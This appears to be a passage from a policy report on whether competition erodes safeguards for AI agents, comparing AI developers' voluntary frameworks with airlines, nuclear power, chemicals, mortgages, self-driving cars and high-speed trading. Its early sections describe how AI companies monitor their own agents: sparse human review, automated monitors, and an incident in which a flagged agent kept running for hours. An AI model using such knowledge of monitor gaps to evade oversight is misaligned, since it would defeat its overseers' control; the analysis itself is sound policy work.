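Anthropic replaced the old pledge with promises of regular reports on its models' risks and a public list of safety goals. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reached one goal nearly three months early by building an automated system to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders the company pays to look for them. Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably, partly because of this added openness. They note that Anthropic still sets its own goals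 and largely judges its own progress.

### How AI companies supervise their own agents

Developers also set an example through their own use of agents, and the leading companies are moving quickly toward more autonomy. Pistillo and colleagues call these companies' delegation of AI research to agents "handoff" and divide it into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions.

Agents already do much of the coding and research work at Anthropic and OpenAI. Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its shared codebase, and OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 days of agent work for each day of human work. At Anthropic, the share of AI research work that agents "lead" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. An agent leads a task when it does most of it from a broad request, though people still supervise the agent and approve the result.

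People review very little of the agents' activity directly. People at Anthropic read about 50 transcripts each week, which Pistillo and colleagues estimate is at most one in a million of the total. At OpenAI, people review between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of the agents' coding sessions.

These tiny shares could be enough if the monitors reliably pick out the worst cases, since people would gain little from reading millions of harmless ones. But outsiders can't tell how well the whole system works. Apollo Research has tested the automated reviewers in both companies' coding products by planting failures for them to find, but nobody has published a similar test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Those people may also act too slowly. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later,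 but the agent's run continued for another two and a half hours.

Companies have delegated decisions the least. Pistillo and colleagues' summary describes agents as increasingly handling safety assessments and release decisions, but in their more detailed discussion, people still choose the broad direction of research and decide whether to release a model. One early sign of change is an Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and people only set the direction. Developers expect agents to be able to build their successors without human involvement by 2027 or 2028.

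Pistillo and colleagues argue that competition will push companies to remove the remaining human steps, because those steps become bottlenecks as agents speed up everything else. Automated checks face the same pressure, since a monitor that stopped suspicious agents more readily would be safer but would interrupt more legitimate work.

The evidence fits this argument without proving it. Even a company with no rivals might replace human review with monitors to speed up research and cut costs. The figures also come from the companies themselves, and each company chooses what to measure. Still, both companies have reached a similar arrangement, in which agents act freely while other AI systems watch them, and both now sell a version of it to programmers, Anthropic as auto mode and OpenAI as Auto-review. Customers who follow the developers' example will therefore give agents more autonomy, regardless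 of the safety frameworks' provisions on catastrophes.

### Asking for binding limits

Amodei's November essay outlines a law that would require leading developers to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. The law would also control the pace of AI development, including how fast AI can improve itself. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one.

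Anthropic has already adopted a shorter wait of 14 days. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and is moving more than 100 staff to safety work. Anthropic took these expensive steps without waiting for a law, which is evidence against the view that competition makes all voluntary restraint impossible. Investors did not seem to mind. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, though shares can move for many reasons.

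Anthropic accepted on its own only about a sixth to a quarter of the delay that it wants the law to impose on everyone. Some of the difference may be practical, since a company can start with a short wait and lengthen it later. But one would also expect such a gap from a company that fears falling behind its rivals.

OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI suggests measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan objects that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to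 game. If so, an honest company would slow down while a rival adjusted its training to score under the limit without making its models less capable.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September, is less ambitious. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should check. The accord sets a common deadline, as the Seoul summit did, but it is voluntary, so a company that found the audits too expensive could withdraw.

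Critics suspect the companies' motives. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. The worry is reasonable because a large company can afford auditors and evaluators more easily than a small one, and a limit on the pace of development could protect whoever is ahead when it begins. But a wait before using a new frontier model would mainly affect the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. In its scaling policy, Anthropic also asks regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. Whether the plan amounts to capture will depend on details such as which companies it covers and who can grant exceptions.

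Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, makes nearly the opposite complaint. In *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, he told Axios that AI companies had stalled meaningful regulation for years and so had only themselves to blame for the race. He said the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. The two criticisms are compatible, because a company might resist rules while it is catching up and support them once it leads.

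The companies' new proposals suggest that the people who know the costs of restraint best don't expect rivals to copy it voluntarily when it is expensive. They aren't an admission that the race to the top never worked. Amodei still believes in it, though he also describes the commercial race to the bottom as "very real". The proposals are evidence of what the companies believe, and the companies have a commercial interest in being believed. But that belief fits their record. Frameworks spread within months or years, while the promise to pause didn't last even at the company that made it.

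Deployers may follow the same pattern on a smaller scale. A shop might copy a daily cap on refunds from a company it admires, because a cap costs almost nothing. It is less likely to pay someone to check every large refund, as that company does, unless its customers or the law require it.

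## What happened to safety standards in other competitive industries?

Safety held up under competition in American airlines and nuclear power, where a regulator could ground the planes or shut down the reactors. Standards fell in mortgage lending before 2008, when lenders could pass bad loans on to someone else. In the chemical industry, a voluntary code did not speed up cuts in pollution, although it may have prevented accidents. In self-driving cars, the closest parallel to AI agents, the most careful of three well-known companies came out ahead, but regulators contributed a lot to that outcome.

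### Airlines after deregulation

Until 1978 a federal board controlled American airlines' fares and routes, so they had little room to compete on price. Congress then removed most of those controls, and many people feared that airlines would skimp on pilots and maintenance to offer cheaper tickets. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which sets the safety rules, kept its powers.

Flying continued to get safer after airline deregulation. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991) reports 54% fewer accidents per million flights in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before. Safety had already been improving for decades, so a better test is whether the improvement slowed, and Rose found little sign that it had. Accident rates from 1987 to 1990 were slightly above the earlier trend, but four years are too few to distinguish a real change from chance.

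After deregulation, airlines loosened at least one practice by letting engines go longer between workshop visits, but the engines were no more likely to shut down. Accidents that started with an equipment failure fell by 71%. The airlines seem to have cut maintenance that added little safety, as a firm might drop an approval step that catches almost no errors.

The average could still hide poor safety at weaker airlines. From 1979 to 1986, passengers on 19 new jet airlines had a 1 in 870,000 chance of dying on a given flight, compared with 1 in 11.8 million on established airlines. But the figure for new airlines is based on only three fatal accidents, each at a different airline, so the comparison is uncertain. Most studies that counted all accidents, including nonfatal ones, found the new airlines no less safe.

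The evidence on profits is stronger. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 large airlines from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating margin rose by 7.6 percentage points, its expected accident rate the next year fell by about 7%, for example from 3.42 to 3.17 per million flights. The link also appeared when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years, so it can't be explained only by some managers being better at both profit and safety. It was clearest at the smaller airlines and absent at the largest, perhaps because the FAA watched the largest more closely or they could borrow more easily in a bad year.

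Madsen's later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 complicates this. According to BYU, the study found that airlines were safest when their financial results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. If so, the danger is greatest when a firm is close to its profit target and a small saving could be enough to reach it. Both results suggest looking at individual firms' finances, since competition can put some firms under financial pressure while the industry's average safety improves.

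Passengers alone don't seem to have kept airlines careful. Savage notes in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* that airlines hardly ever compare their safety records with a rival's in advertisements, and that passengers can't tell most large airlines apart on safety. In American data, an airline that had a crash lost the equivalent of 10% to 15% of one month's traffic before customers came back. The effect on its insurance costs lasted longer. Mitchell and Maloney, whose work Rose reviews, estimated that a crash caused by pilot error raised those costs by about $10 million in total, a third to a half of the fall in the airline's market value.

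Airlines haven't all cut safety to the minimum, although Akerlof's model of the used-car market suggests they would when passengers can't judge how safe each airline is. Savage thinks this is partly because passengers can at least recognise a notoriously bad airline. The FAA's minimum standards probably matter more. When the FAA tightened its rules for small commuter airlines in 1978, their passengers' death rate fell by more than half over the following years. Most of the drop was in the kinds of accidents the new rules were meant to prevent, such as those caused by pilot error or faulty equipment.

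### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran other reactors realised that another accident could close them all, because the country had other ways to make electricity. That December they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect each other's plants. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees describes INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation.

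*A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) explains how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) puts pressure on its members. Its inspectors, many on loan from other plants, grade each plant on how its staff and equipment perform. At an annual meeting, INPO's president shows the grades to all the chief executives, from the best plant to the worst. One executive called this "management by embarrassment". At first INPO also sent its written reports to the whole industry, but inspectors softened their criticism because executives worried about who else might read it. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner, and says discussions became franker.

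Embarrassment didn't always work. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO found that managers weren't enforcing standards, and a year later it found serious problems again. A stern letter and a private meeting with the chief executive changed little. INPO then convened an industry panel, whose harsh criticism led the company's board to push its top managers into early retirement. Their replacements made the changes, and the plant improved.

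INPO can't close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can. INPO twice gave the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. James Ellis, who ran INPO, also lists insurance rates among the ways it holds operators to account. A company that ignored its peers could therefore lose a great deal of money.

The United States has had no major nuclear accident since Three Mile Island, and unplanned shutdowns have become rarer. INPO's own index of plant performance almost doubled between 1995 and 2004, although the index measures output as well as safety. Plants were also coming under fewer owners and standardising their procedures, so INPO wasn't responsible for all of the improvement.

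Critics thought the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was too weak. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* (1999), a report by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the commission had essentially left the nuclear industry to regulate itself. If that was true, the threat of a shutdown may have mattered more than how often the NRC ordered one.

Nuclear operators had cooperated on safety while the government set their prices, so they weren't competing much. Then, around 2000, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that had to sell their electricity at market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared these reactors with the ones that stayed under price regulation. The reactors that had to compete produced more electricity and had, if anything, fewer fires, unplanned power changes and serious rule violations.

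The improvement may not be real. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* corrects several problems with the data and methods in this research and finds a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, which disappears when 2008 and 2009 are excluded. There is still no sign that competition made the reactors less safe, although neither analysis can measure the risk of a disaster directly.

Hausman's explanation is that a running reactor is very profitable, so its owner wants to avoid any incident that would lead to a long shutdown. This works only if a regulator will shut down an unsafe plant. Otherwise the same profits are a reason to keep running. Taylor and Wolak put the cost of running a reactor at about $15 per megawatt-hour, while electricity usually sells for $50 to $60 and occasionally for as much as $3,000. By stopping for an hour to check a fault, the owner of a 1,000-megawatt reactor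 gives up about $40,000 when the price is $55 and nearly $3 million when it is $3,000.

Businesses that use AI agents could face the same temptation. A shop that would pause its refund agent on a quiet day to look into an odd payment may leave the agent running during the Christmas rush.

### How strict rules spread to other markets

Strict rules in one market can raise standards in others. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995). California had tighter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and Californians bought too many cars for manufacturers to ignore the state. Other states later adopted its limits. German manufacturers, which already made cleaner cars for the American market, supported stricter limits in Europe because meeting them would cost German companies less than it would cost their rivals.

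The effect depends on the market being large enough to matter and the product being expensive to make in two versions. It is also stronger for rules about what a product does than for rules about how a company makes it. California requires the cars sold there to have clean exhaust, but it allows the sale of shirts from factories with almost any safety record.

Approval settings for AI agents don't fit these conditions well, because software companies can offer different settings to different customers at almost no cost. Anthropic already does this when it changes a default on its smaller plans before its Enterprise plan. If one country required human approval for large payments, a developer could turn on the requirement only there. Strict rules are more likely to spread when they require something expensive to build twice, such as a detailed log of an agent's actions or a model trained to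 resist malicious instructions.

Even strict product rules need enforcement. Volkswagen sold diesel cars in California for years with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution to legal levels only during them. The cars exceeded the limits on the road, but researchers and regulators did not expose the scheme until 2015.

### The chemical industry's voluntary code

American chemical companies also had a shared reputation to protect. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and over the decade the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care, a code that every member had to adopt. The code listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution. Companies graded their own progress, nobody had to check the grades,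 and by the late 1990s the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* tracked emissions, weighted by toxicity, at 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. Companies that joined the industry's voluntary code tended to pollute more than others of their size and type. After joining, they reduced their pollution no faster than non-members, and in some versions of the analysis more slowly. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large improvement that had nothing to do with the code.

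King and Lenox think some companies joined for the good name and then did little to earn it. They are cautious about claiming that the code made members worse, because members' slower improvement disappeared in the analysis that best controlled for differences between companies. But Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013) estimates that the code raised pollution at members' plants by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside it, using data up to 2001 and methods meant to correct for the kind of company that joins.

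But the code may have prevented accidents. A companion paper, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), estimates that the code prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A different method gives a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would be a fall of about 15% from the same starting rate. Both methods found a reduction, but its size is very uncertain.

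The difference between pollution and accidents makes sense if companies follow a voluntary code where it serves their own interests. An explosion wrecks the company's equipment, injures its workers and makes the news. Routine emissions drift over the neighbours, who may never find out what they are breathing. Members had the same codes and the same lack of penalties for both, so this comparison is more informative than most comparisons between industries. It suggests that businesses might readily follow the parts of a voluntary code for AI agents that prevent errors that cost them money, and neglect the parts that protect rejected job applicants or wrongly refused customers.

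King argues, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that successful programmes have an outside force to discipline members and an impartial way to judge whether they comply. Responsible Care began requiring independent certification in 2005. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* compares 1,460 plants before and after the change and finds no significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a small benefit. Certification may also do little when a poor result has no serious consequences, whereas INPO's inspectors could get a chief executive removed.

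### Mortgage lending before 2008

A mortgage lender's main safeguard is refusing people who probably can't repay, and American lenders refused fewer of them in the years before the financial crisis. *Credit Booms and Lending Standards* (Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2012) studied which applications lenders turned down in different parts of the country. Standards fell more where lending was growing faster and where lenders sold more of their loans to investors. Established lenders also lowered their standards when large new competitors entered their area.

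This resembles the race to the bottom that people fear with AI agents. The evidence isn't conclusive, because new lenders may have picked places where standards were already about to fall. Refusal rates can also fall because better borrowers apply, although the researchers tried to account for local economic conditions.

Lenders could be careless because they could sell the loans. Suppose a lender earns a $3,000 fee on a mortgage with a one in five chance of a default that would lose $60,000. If it keeps the loan, its expected loss is $12,000, so it should charge a much higher interest rate or refuse the loan. If it can sell the loan to investors who think the risk is small, it keeps the $3,000 and they bear any loss. Many borrowers also welcomed lenient lenders, like the drivers who avoided strict emissions testers.

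Financial supervisors had powers they didn't use. Taylor and Wolak blame the regulators of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that bought and guaranteed mortgages, for tolerating excessive risk under heavy lobbying. Oversight of the big investment banks was partly voluntary. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission began a programme that left the banks to assess their own risks. The agency's chairman ended it four years later and called it "fundamentally flawed", according to the US National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which looked to other industries for lessons after the 2010 spill.

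Taylor and Wolak also suggest why banks never policed each other as reactor operators did. An accident at one nuclear plant threatens every operator because a country can give up nuclear power. Every country needs banks, so a bank could expect its industry to survive a rival's recklessness. AI agents are probably more like banks. If one shop's refund agent failed disastrously, it might embarrass other shops that use agents, but few people would expect it to end the use of agents.

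### Self-driving cars

Several companies raced to deploy self-driving cars, which act in the world with little or no human supervision. Judging by the details, regulators deserve at least as much credit for Waymo's lead over Uber and Cruise as the market does, although Narayanan and Kapoor credit the market.

Uber first tried to avoid the strictest of them. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company refused to apply for a testing permit. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, which had few rules and welcomed them. This was the reverse of the California effect, because a company has to meet California's standards to sell cars there but can test them somewhere else.

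In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if needed. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the operator had been looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little to address their complacency. Uber had recently cut the number of people in each car from two to one. The system detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash but failed to identify her as a pedestrian crossing the road.

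Uber relied on the operator in its self-driving car as a safeguard without making sure that safeguard would work, much as a company might rely on an employee who approves hundreds of refunds a day. Arizona suspended Uber's testing, and in 2020 Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit.

Cruise, owned by General Motors, expanded quickly in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The department said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about them, including by not disclosing the dragging at first. Cruise later admitted giving federal regulators a false report. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis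 in December 2024.

Cruise might have survived if companies had not needed permits or had to report crashes. A human driver hit the pedestrian first, and the public might never have learned what happened next. Since 2021, federal rules have required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and California has its own reporting rules. These reports let outsiders compare companies, and the permits gave the state a quick way to act on what it learned.

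Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, expanded more slowly and kept its permits. By the end of 2025 it was carrying paying passengers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reported that in the 127 million miles its cars drove without a human driver up to September 2025, they had 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Waymo calculated this itself, and choosing a fair human comparison is difficult, but other researchers can check its work because it used crash reports that it has to file with the government. Regulators continue to find faults, and in December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses.

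California also made companies report how often a human took over from a self-driving car during testing. This figure wasn't useful, because companies disagreed about which takeovers to count and could improve their figures by testing on easy roads. A company would find it much harder to justify not counting a crash that injured someone.

Waymo may also have been cautious partly because its wealthy owner, Alphabet, could pay for years of slow testing. Rose's results suggest that money matters for safety in airlines too. With only three companies to compare, nobody can separate the effects of caution, money and better technology.

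Businesses that use AI agents face much weaker requirements than self-driving car companies do. A shop generally needs no permit to let an agent pay refunds, and it usually has no duty to tell anyone when the agent makes a serious mistake. A regulator could start by copying the most useful part of the self-driving rules, the requirement to report serious harm, which would cost careful businesses little.

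### Comparing the cases

The table compares the cases on four conditions that could explain their outcomes. Responsible Care has two rows because its results for pollution and accidents differed.

| Case | Can outsiders see the harm? | Does it fall on customers? | Do firms share a reputation? | Can someone enforce the rules? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines after 1978 | Yes, in crashes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Kept getting safer |
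| Nuclear power after 1979 | Accidents yes, poor practice mostly to peers | Mostly no | Strongly | Yes | Safer |
| California's car rules | Through testing | Mostly no | Weakly | Yes | Strict rules spread |
| Responsible Care, pollution | Partly, in public data | No | Yes | Hardly | No faster than non-members |
| Responsible Care, accidents | Yes | Mostly no | Yes | Hardly | Probably fewer |
| Mortgages before 2008 | Only years later | Partly | Weakly | Yes, but regulators held back | Standards fell |
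| Self-driving cars | Yes, through crash reports | Partly | Partly | Yes | The careful firm led |

Enforcement fits the results best. Every case with an active enforcer went well, and in the only success without one, accidents hurt the companies themselves. Harm to customers seems to matter less, since few people who buy electricity or cars suffer directly from a carelessly run reactor or a dirty exhaust. A shared reputation helped the reactor operators but did little to reduce chemical pollution, perhaps because they could check on each other and the chemical companies mostly didn't.

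The seven cases in the table are all famous, which probably biases the sample. People study an industry after a disaster or an impressive recovery, and pay less attention to one where competition slowly weakened a safeguard and nothing dramatic followed. Seven cases are also too few to separate the effects of four conditions that often occur together. A fairer test would choose the industries before looking at their safety records, for example by taking every American industry that the government deregulated in the 1970s and 1980s. Until someone does that, comparisons within a single industry, such as the one between reactors that had to compete and those that didn't, deserve more weight than the table.

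## What did the speed race in algorithmic trading do to safeguards?

The race for speed gave trading firms a reason to cut safety checks, and some did. A check delays an order, and a firm can lose a trade if its order arrives a few millionths of a second late. Since 2011, a rule has required American brokers to run automatic checks on the orders they send to an exchange, which removed much of the advantage of skipping them. But a year after the rule took effect, faulty software at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading, lost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

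### Why a tiny lead wins the whole trade

On a modern exchange, firms called market makers post prices at which they will buy or sell. Suppose one offers 1,000 shares at £10.00, and a jump in share prices in Chicago makes them worth £10.01. The market maker rushes to cancel its offer while other firms rush to buy at the old price. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in the order it receives them. If a rival's message arrives first, even by a microsecond (a millionth of a second), that rival buys all 1,000 shares and makes £10, and the other buyers get nothing.

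Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame this on the design of the exchanges. Even if every firm saw the news at the same instant and had the same equipment, one would still win, so each has a reason to keep paying for more speed. They propose that exchanges hold an auction every tenth of a second or so and treat all orders that arrive between auctions as simultaneous. Firms would then compete on price. A firm 10 microseconds faster than its rivals would benefit only if the news broke in the last 10 microseconds before an auction, a chance of 1 in 10,000.

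Researchers had struggled to measure these races because ordinary market records show only the winner. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, obtained every message, including failed attempts, that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange about shares in 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015. Among the 100 largest companies, the average stock had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to a signal, which is at least 20,000 times as long.

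The average race was worth about £2, but races made up 22% of the trading volume in these stocks. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the prizes total about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. Other investors pay much of this, because market makers set slightly worse prices to cover what they lose in races. The estimate extrapolates from one exchange in 2015, so it is only a rough guide to today's sums. Computerised trading has made investing much cheaper overall, so the waste comes from the race rather than the automation.

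### How safety checks became a handicap

Before an order leaves a firm, software can check it against preset limits and reject it if it is far too large, is priced far from the market, or would take a client past its credit limit. These pre-trade checks are quick, but trading races are fast enough for even a short delay to matter. *Controlling risk in a lightning-speed trading environment* (Clark, 2010) cites an estimate that every 100 miles between a firm's computers and the exchange adds a thousandth of a second. By that estimate, a check that takes 10 microseconds delays an order as much as moving the firm's computers a mile further away. To reduce the delay from distance, trading firms were paying exchanges for space beside the machines that match orders.

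Only members, mostly brokers, can trade directly on an American exchange, so other firms trade under a broker's identification code. The broker is legally responsible for those trades. Normally a client's orders pass through the broker's systems, where the broker can check them. Under "naked access", brokers let clients send orders straight to the exchange with no checks. Some brokers relied on a client's assurance that it had its own controls. Naked access made trading faster for clients and brought brokers more business.

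A consultancy estimated that naked access made up 38% of American share trading in 2009, a figure that is often quoted. A broker that wanted tighter rules gave a range of 10% to 38%, so the exact share is uncertain, but the practice was clearly common.

Some accidents from this period involved missing controls. Clark reports that the futures broker MF Global had removed trading limits to speed up its systems before a rogue trader there lost $141.5 million in 2008. In 2003 an American trading firm became insolvent in 16 seconds after an employee who didn't work with algorithms switched one on, and the firm took 47 minutes to notice.

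The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, worried that competition would spread naked access. Its *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) said that some brokers had refused to offer it because of the risk, but "could be compelled by competitive and economic pressures" to do so. That would be a race to the bottom, but the SEC was making a prediction and did not name a careful broker that had given in.

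Better evidence comes from the firms themselves. For *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012), researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago interviewed more than 30 people and companies in the business. Most of the trading firms that built their own systems said they applied fewer checks to some strategies than to others to save time. A few could put a modified strategy into use within minutes. Two thirds of the firms that traded with their own money had lost control of at least one algorithm. One firm's fix for the fault behind its first accident introduced the fault that caused its second. The sample was small, but firms have little reason to invent such admissions.

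### A rule for every broker

Exchanges tried to deal with the problem before the SEC did, mostly by issuing advice. Nasdaq wrote a compulsory rule, but it covered only trading on Nasdaq. The SEC proposed its own rule in January 2010. It called the exchanges' efforts a step in the right direction but wanted one standard for every market, partly so that firms couldn't seek out the market with the weakest rules.

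The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. It covers every broker with direct access to an exchange or a similar trading venue, about 1,375 firms by the SEC's estimate. These brokers must have automatic controls designed to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look like mistakes. With narrow exceptions, the broker must run the controls, so a client can't switch them off. The broker must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

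Such a rule changes the incentive because only relative speed matters in a race. If a check takes 10 microseconds and only one broker runs it, that broker's clients will lose many close races, but if every broker runs it, all the orders arrive 10 microseconds later and the same firms win. The rule also covers brokers' trading with their own money, so a broker can't slow down its clients while exempting itself. Nearly all of the 47 letters the SEC received supported the rule's aim, as one would expect if many firms wanted checks but didn't want to be the only ones running them.

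The rule left some room for competition over checks. Brokers can still compete to check orders faster, and the Chicago Fed found that some advertised how fast their checks were. Brokers can also set generous limits, because the rule requires controls that are "reasonably designed" and lets each firm choose the numbers. Clark warned that strict rules in one country might drive trading to another.

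The SEC accepted that the delay could also make some small firms' strategies unworkable and reduce trading. It estimated that the rule would cost the industry about $113 million a year, roughly a quarter of what Knight lost in one morning, though several firms thought the estimate was far too low.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure back nine years. Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller orders for different exchanges. One of its functions, called Power Peg, counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its computers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the program. Without that step, Power Peg would not stop when an order was complete, but Knight never tested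 for this.

In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange, due to start on 1 August. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's old on/off setting to start the new code. This was safe only if Knight removed the old code from every server. From 27 July a technician installed the new code on Knight's eight servers in stages, but missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed.

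At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems began sending staff automatic emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", and sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and staff didn't usually read them.

When trading began, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders without registering that it had finished. From 212 customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of about 1,500 trades a second. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares by mistake.

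Senior staff saw the problem almost at once, because the unwanted shares were piling up in an internal account with a $2 million limit. But passing the limit didn't trigger any automatic response. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no instructions for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the cause while the program kept trading. While searching, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Those servers then started running Power Peg too, which increased the losses.

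People were watching throughout, much as an employee might oversee a fast agent from a dashboard. They could see the error but couldn't quickly find the cause, and their first idea for fixing it was wrong. A limit could have blocked further orders without anyone knowing the cause.

### What the rule missed

The Market Access Rule already required Knight to have such a limit. It had been in force for a year, and Knight's staff had concluded that the firm complied. According to the SEC, they had mostly listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that these worked. They had not considered what would happen if the order-splitting program went wrong, and Knight's checks came before that program, so the orders it produced went unchecked. The chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply, which wasn't what the rule required, and nobody at Knight noticed the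 difference.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault without asking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

A firm can therefore believe it is following a rule and still lack the protection the rule is meant to provide. The SEC relied on each firm to assess its own controls. A regulator that had tested them, for example by feeding faulty orders into a copy of Knight's system, might have found the gap first.

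It is less clear that competition caused the failure. The SEC did not find that Knight had left out checks to gain speed, and most of the missing precautions, such as having a second person check the installation, would not have slowed trading. A deadline may have contributed, because the SEC approved the exchange's new programme on 3 July, less than a month before it began, although Knight may have started preparing earlier.

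The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule. The fine was less than 3% of what the accident had already cost Knight, so it gave the firm little extra reason to be careful. Three large customers also stopped sending Knight orders for a time, and within a year it had merged with another trading firm. The settlement probably had more effect by requiring an outside consultant to review Knight's controls and by showing other brokers in detail what the SEC expected.

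Enforcement mattered more at Wedbush Securities, a broker in Los Angeles. The SEC found that Wedbush let thousands of essentially anonymous foreign traders send orders directly to American markets after the rule banned this, and earned more commissions as a result. Unlike Knight, Wedbush was making money from its weak controls, so it had less reason to fix them on its own. It admitted wrongdoing and paid $2.44 million (SEC 2014). Whether that was enough to deter others depends on how much Wedbush earned from these clients and how likely the SEC was to catch it.

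### Later safeguards

After Knight's failure, the Chicago Fed recommended limits on how many orders a firm can send in a given time, limits on its daily losses, and a "kill switch" that stops its trading immediately. Many exchanges now offer kill switches. They work well against a runaway program, provided someone knows when to trigger them or software does so automatically.

American exchanges also introduced price bands in 2013. For most of the day, shares in the largest companies can't trade more than about 5% above or below their recent average price. If a share stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in it pauses for five minutes. On 24 August 2015, when markets opened in turmoil, the bands triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. They prevented trades at even stranger prices, but so many pauses also made it hard to work out what some funds were worth, and the exchanges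 later adjusted the system.

Price bands wouldn't have saved Knight. They protect other investors from extreme prices, but a firm can lose huge sums trading at ordinary prices. Knight's orders made up more than a fifth of the trading and contributed to price moves of over 5% in only 75 of the 154 stocks.

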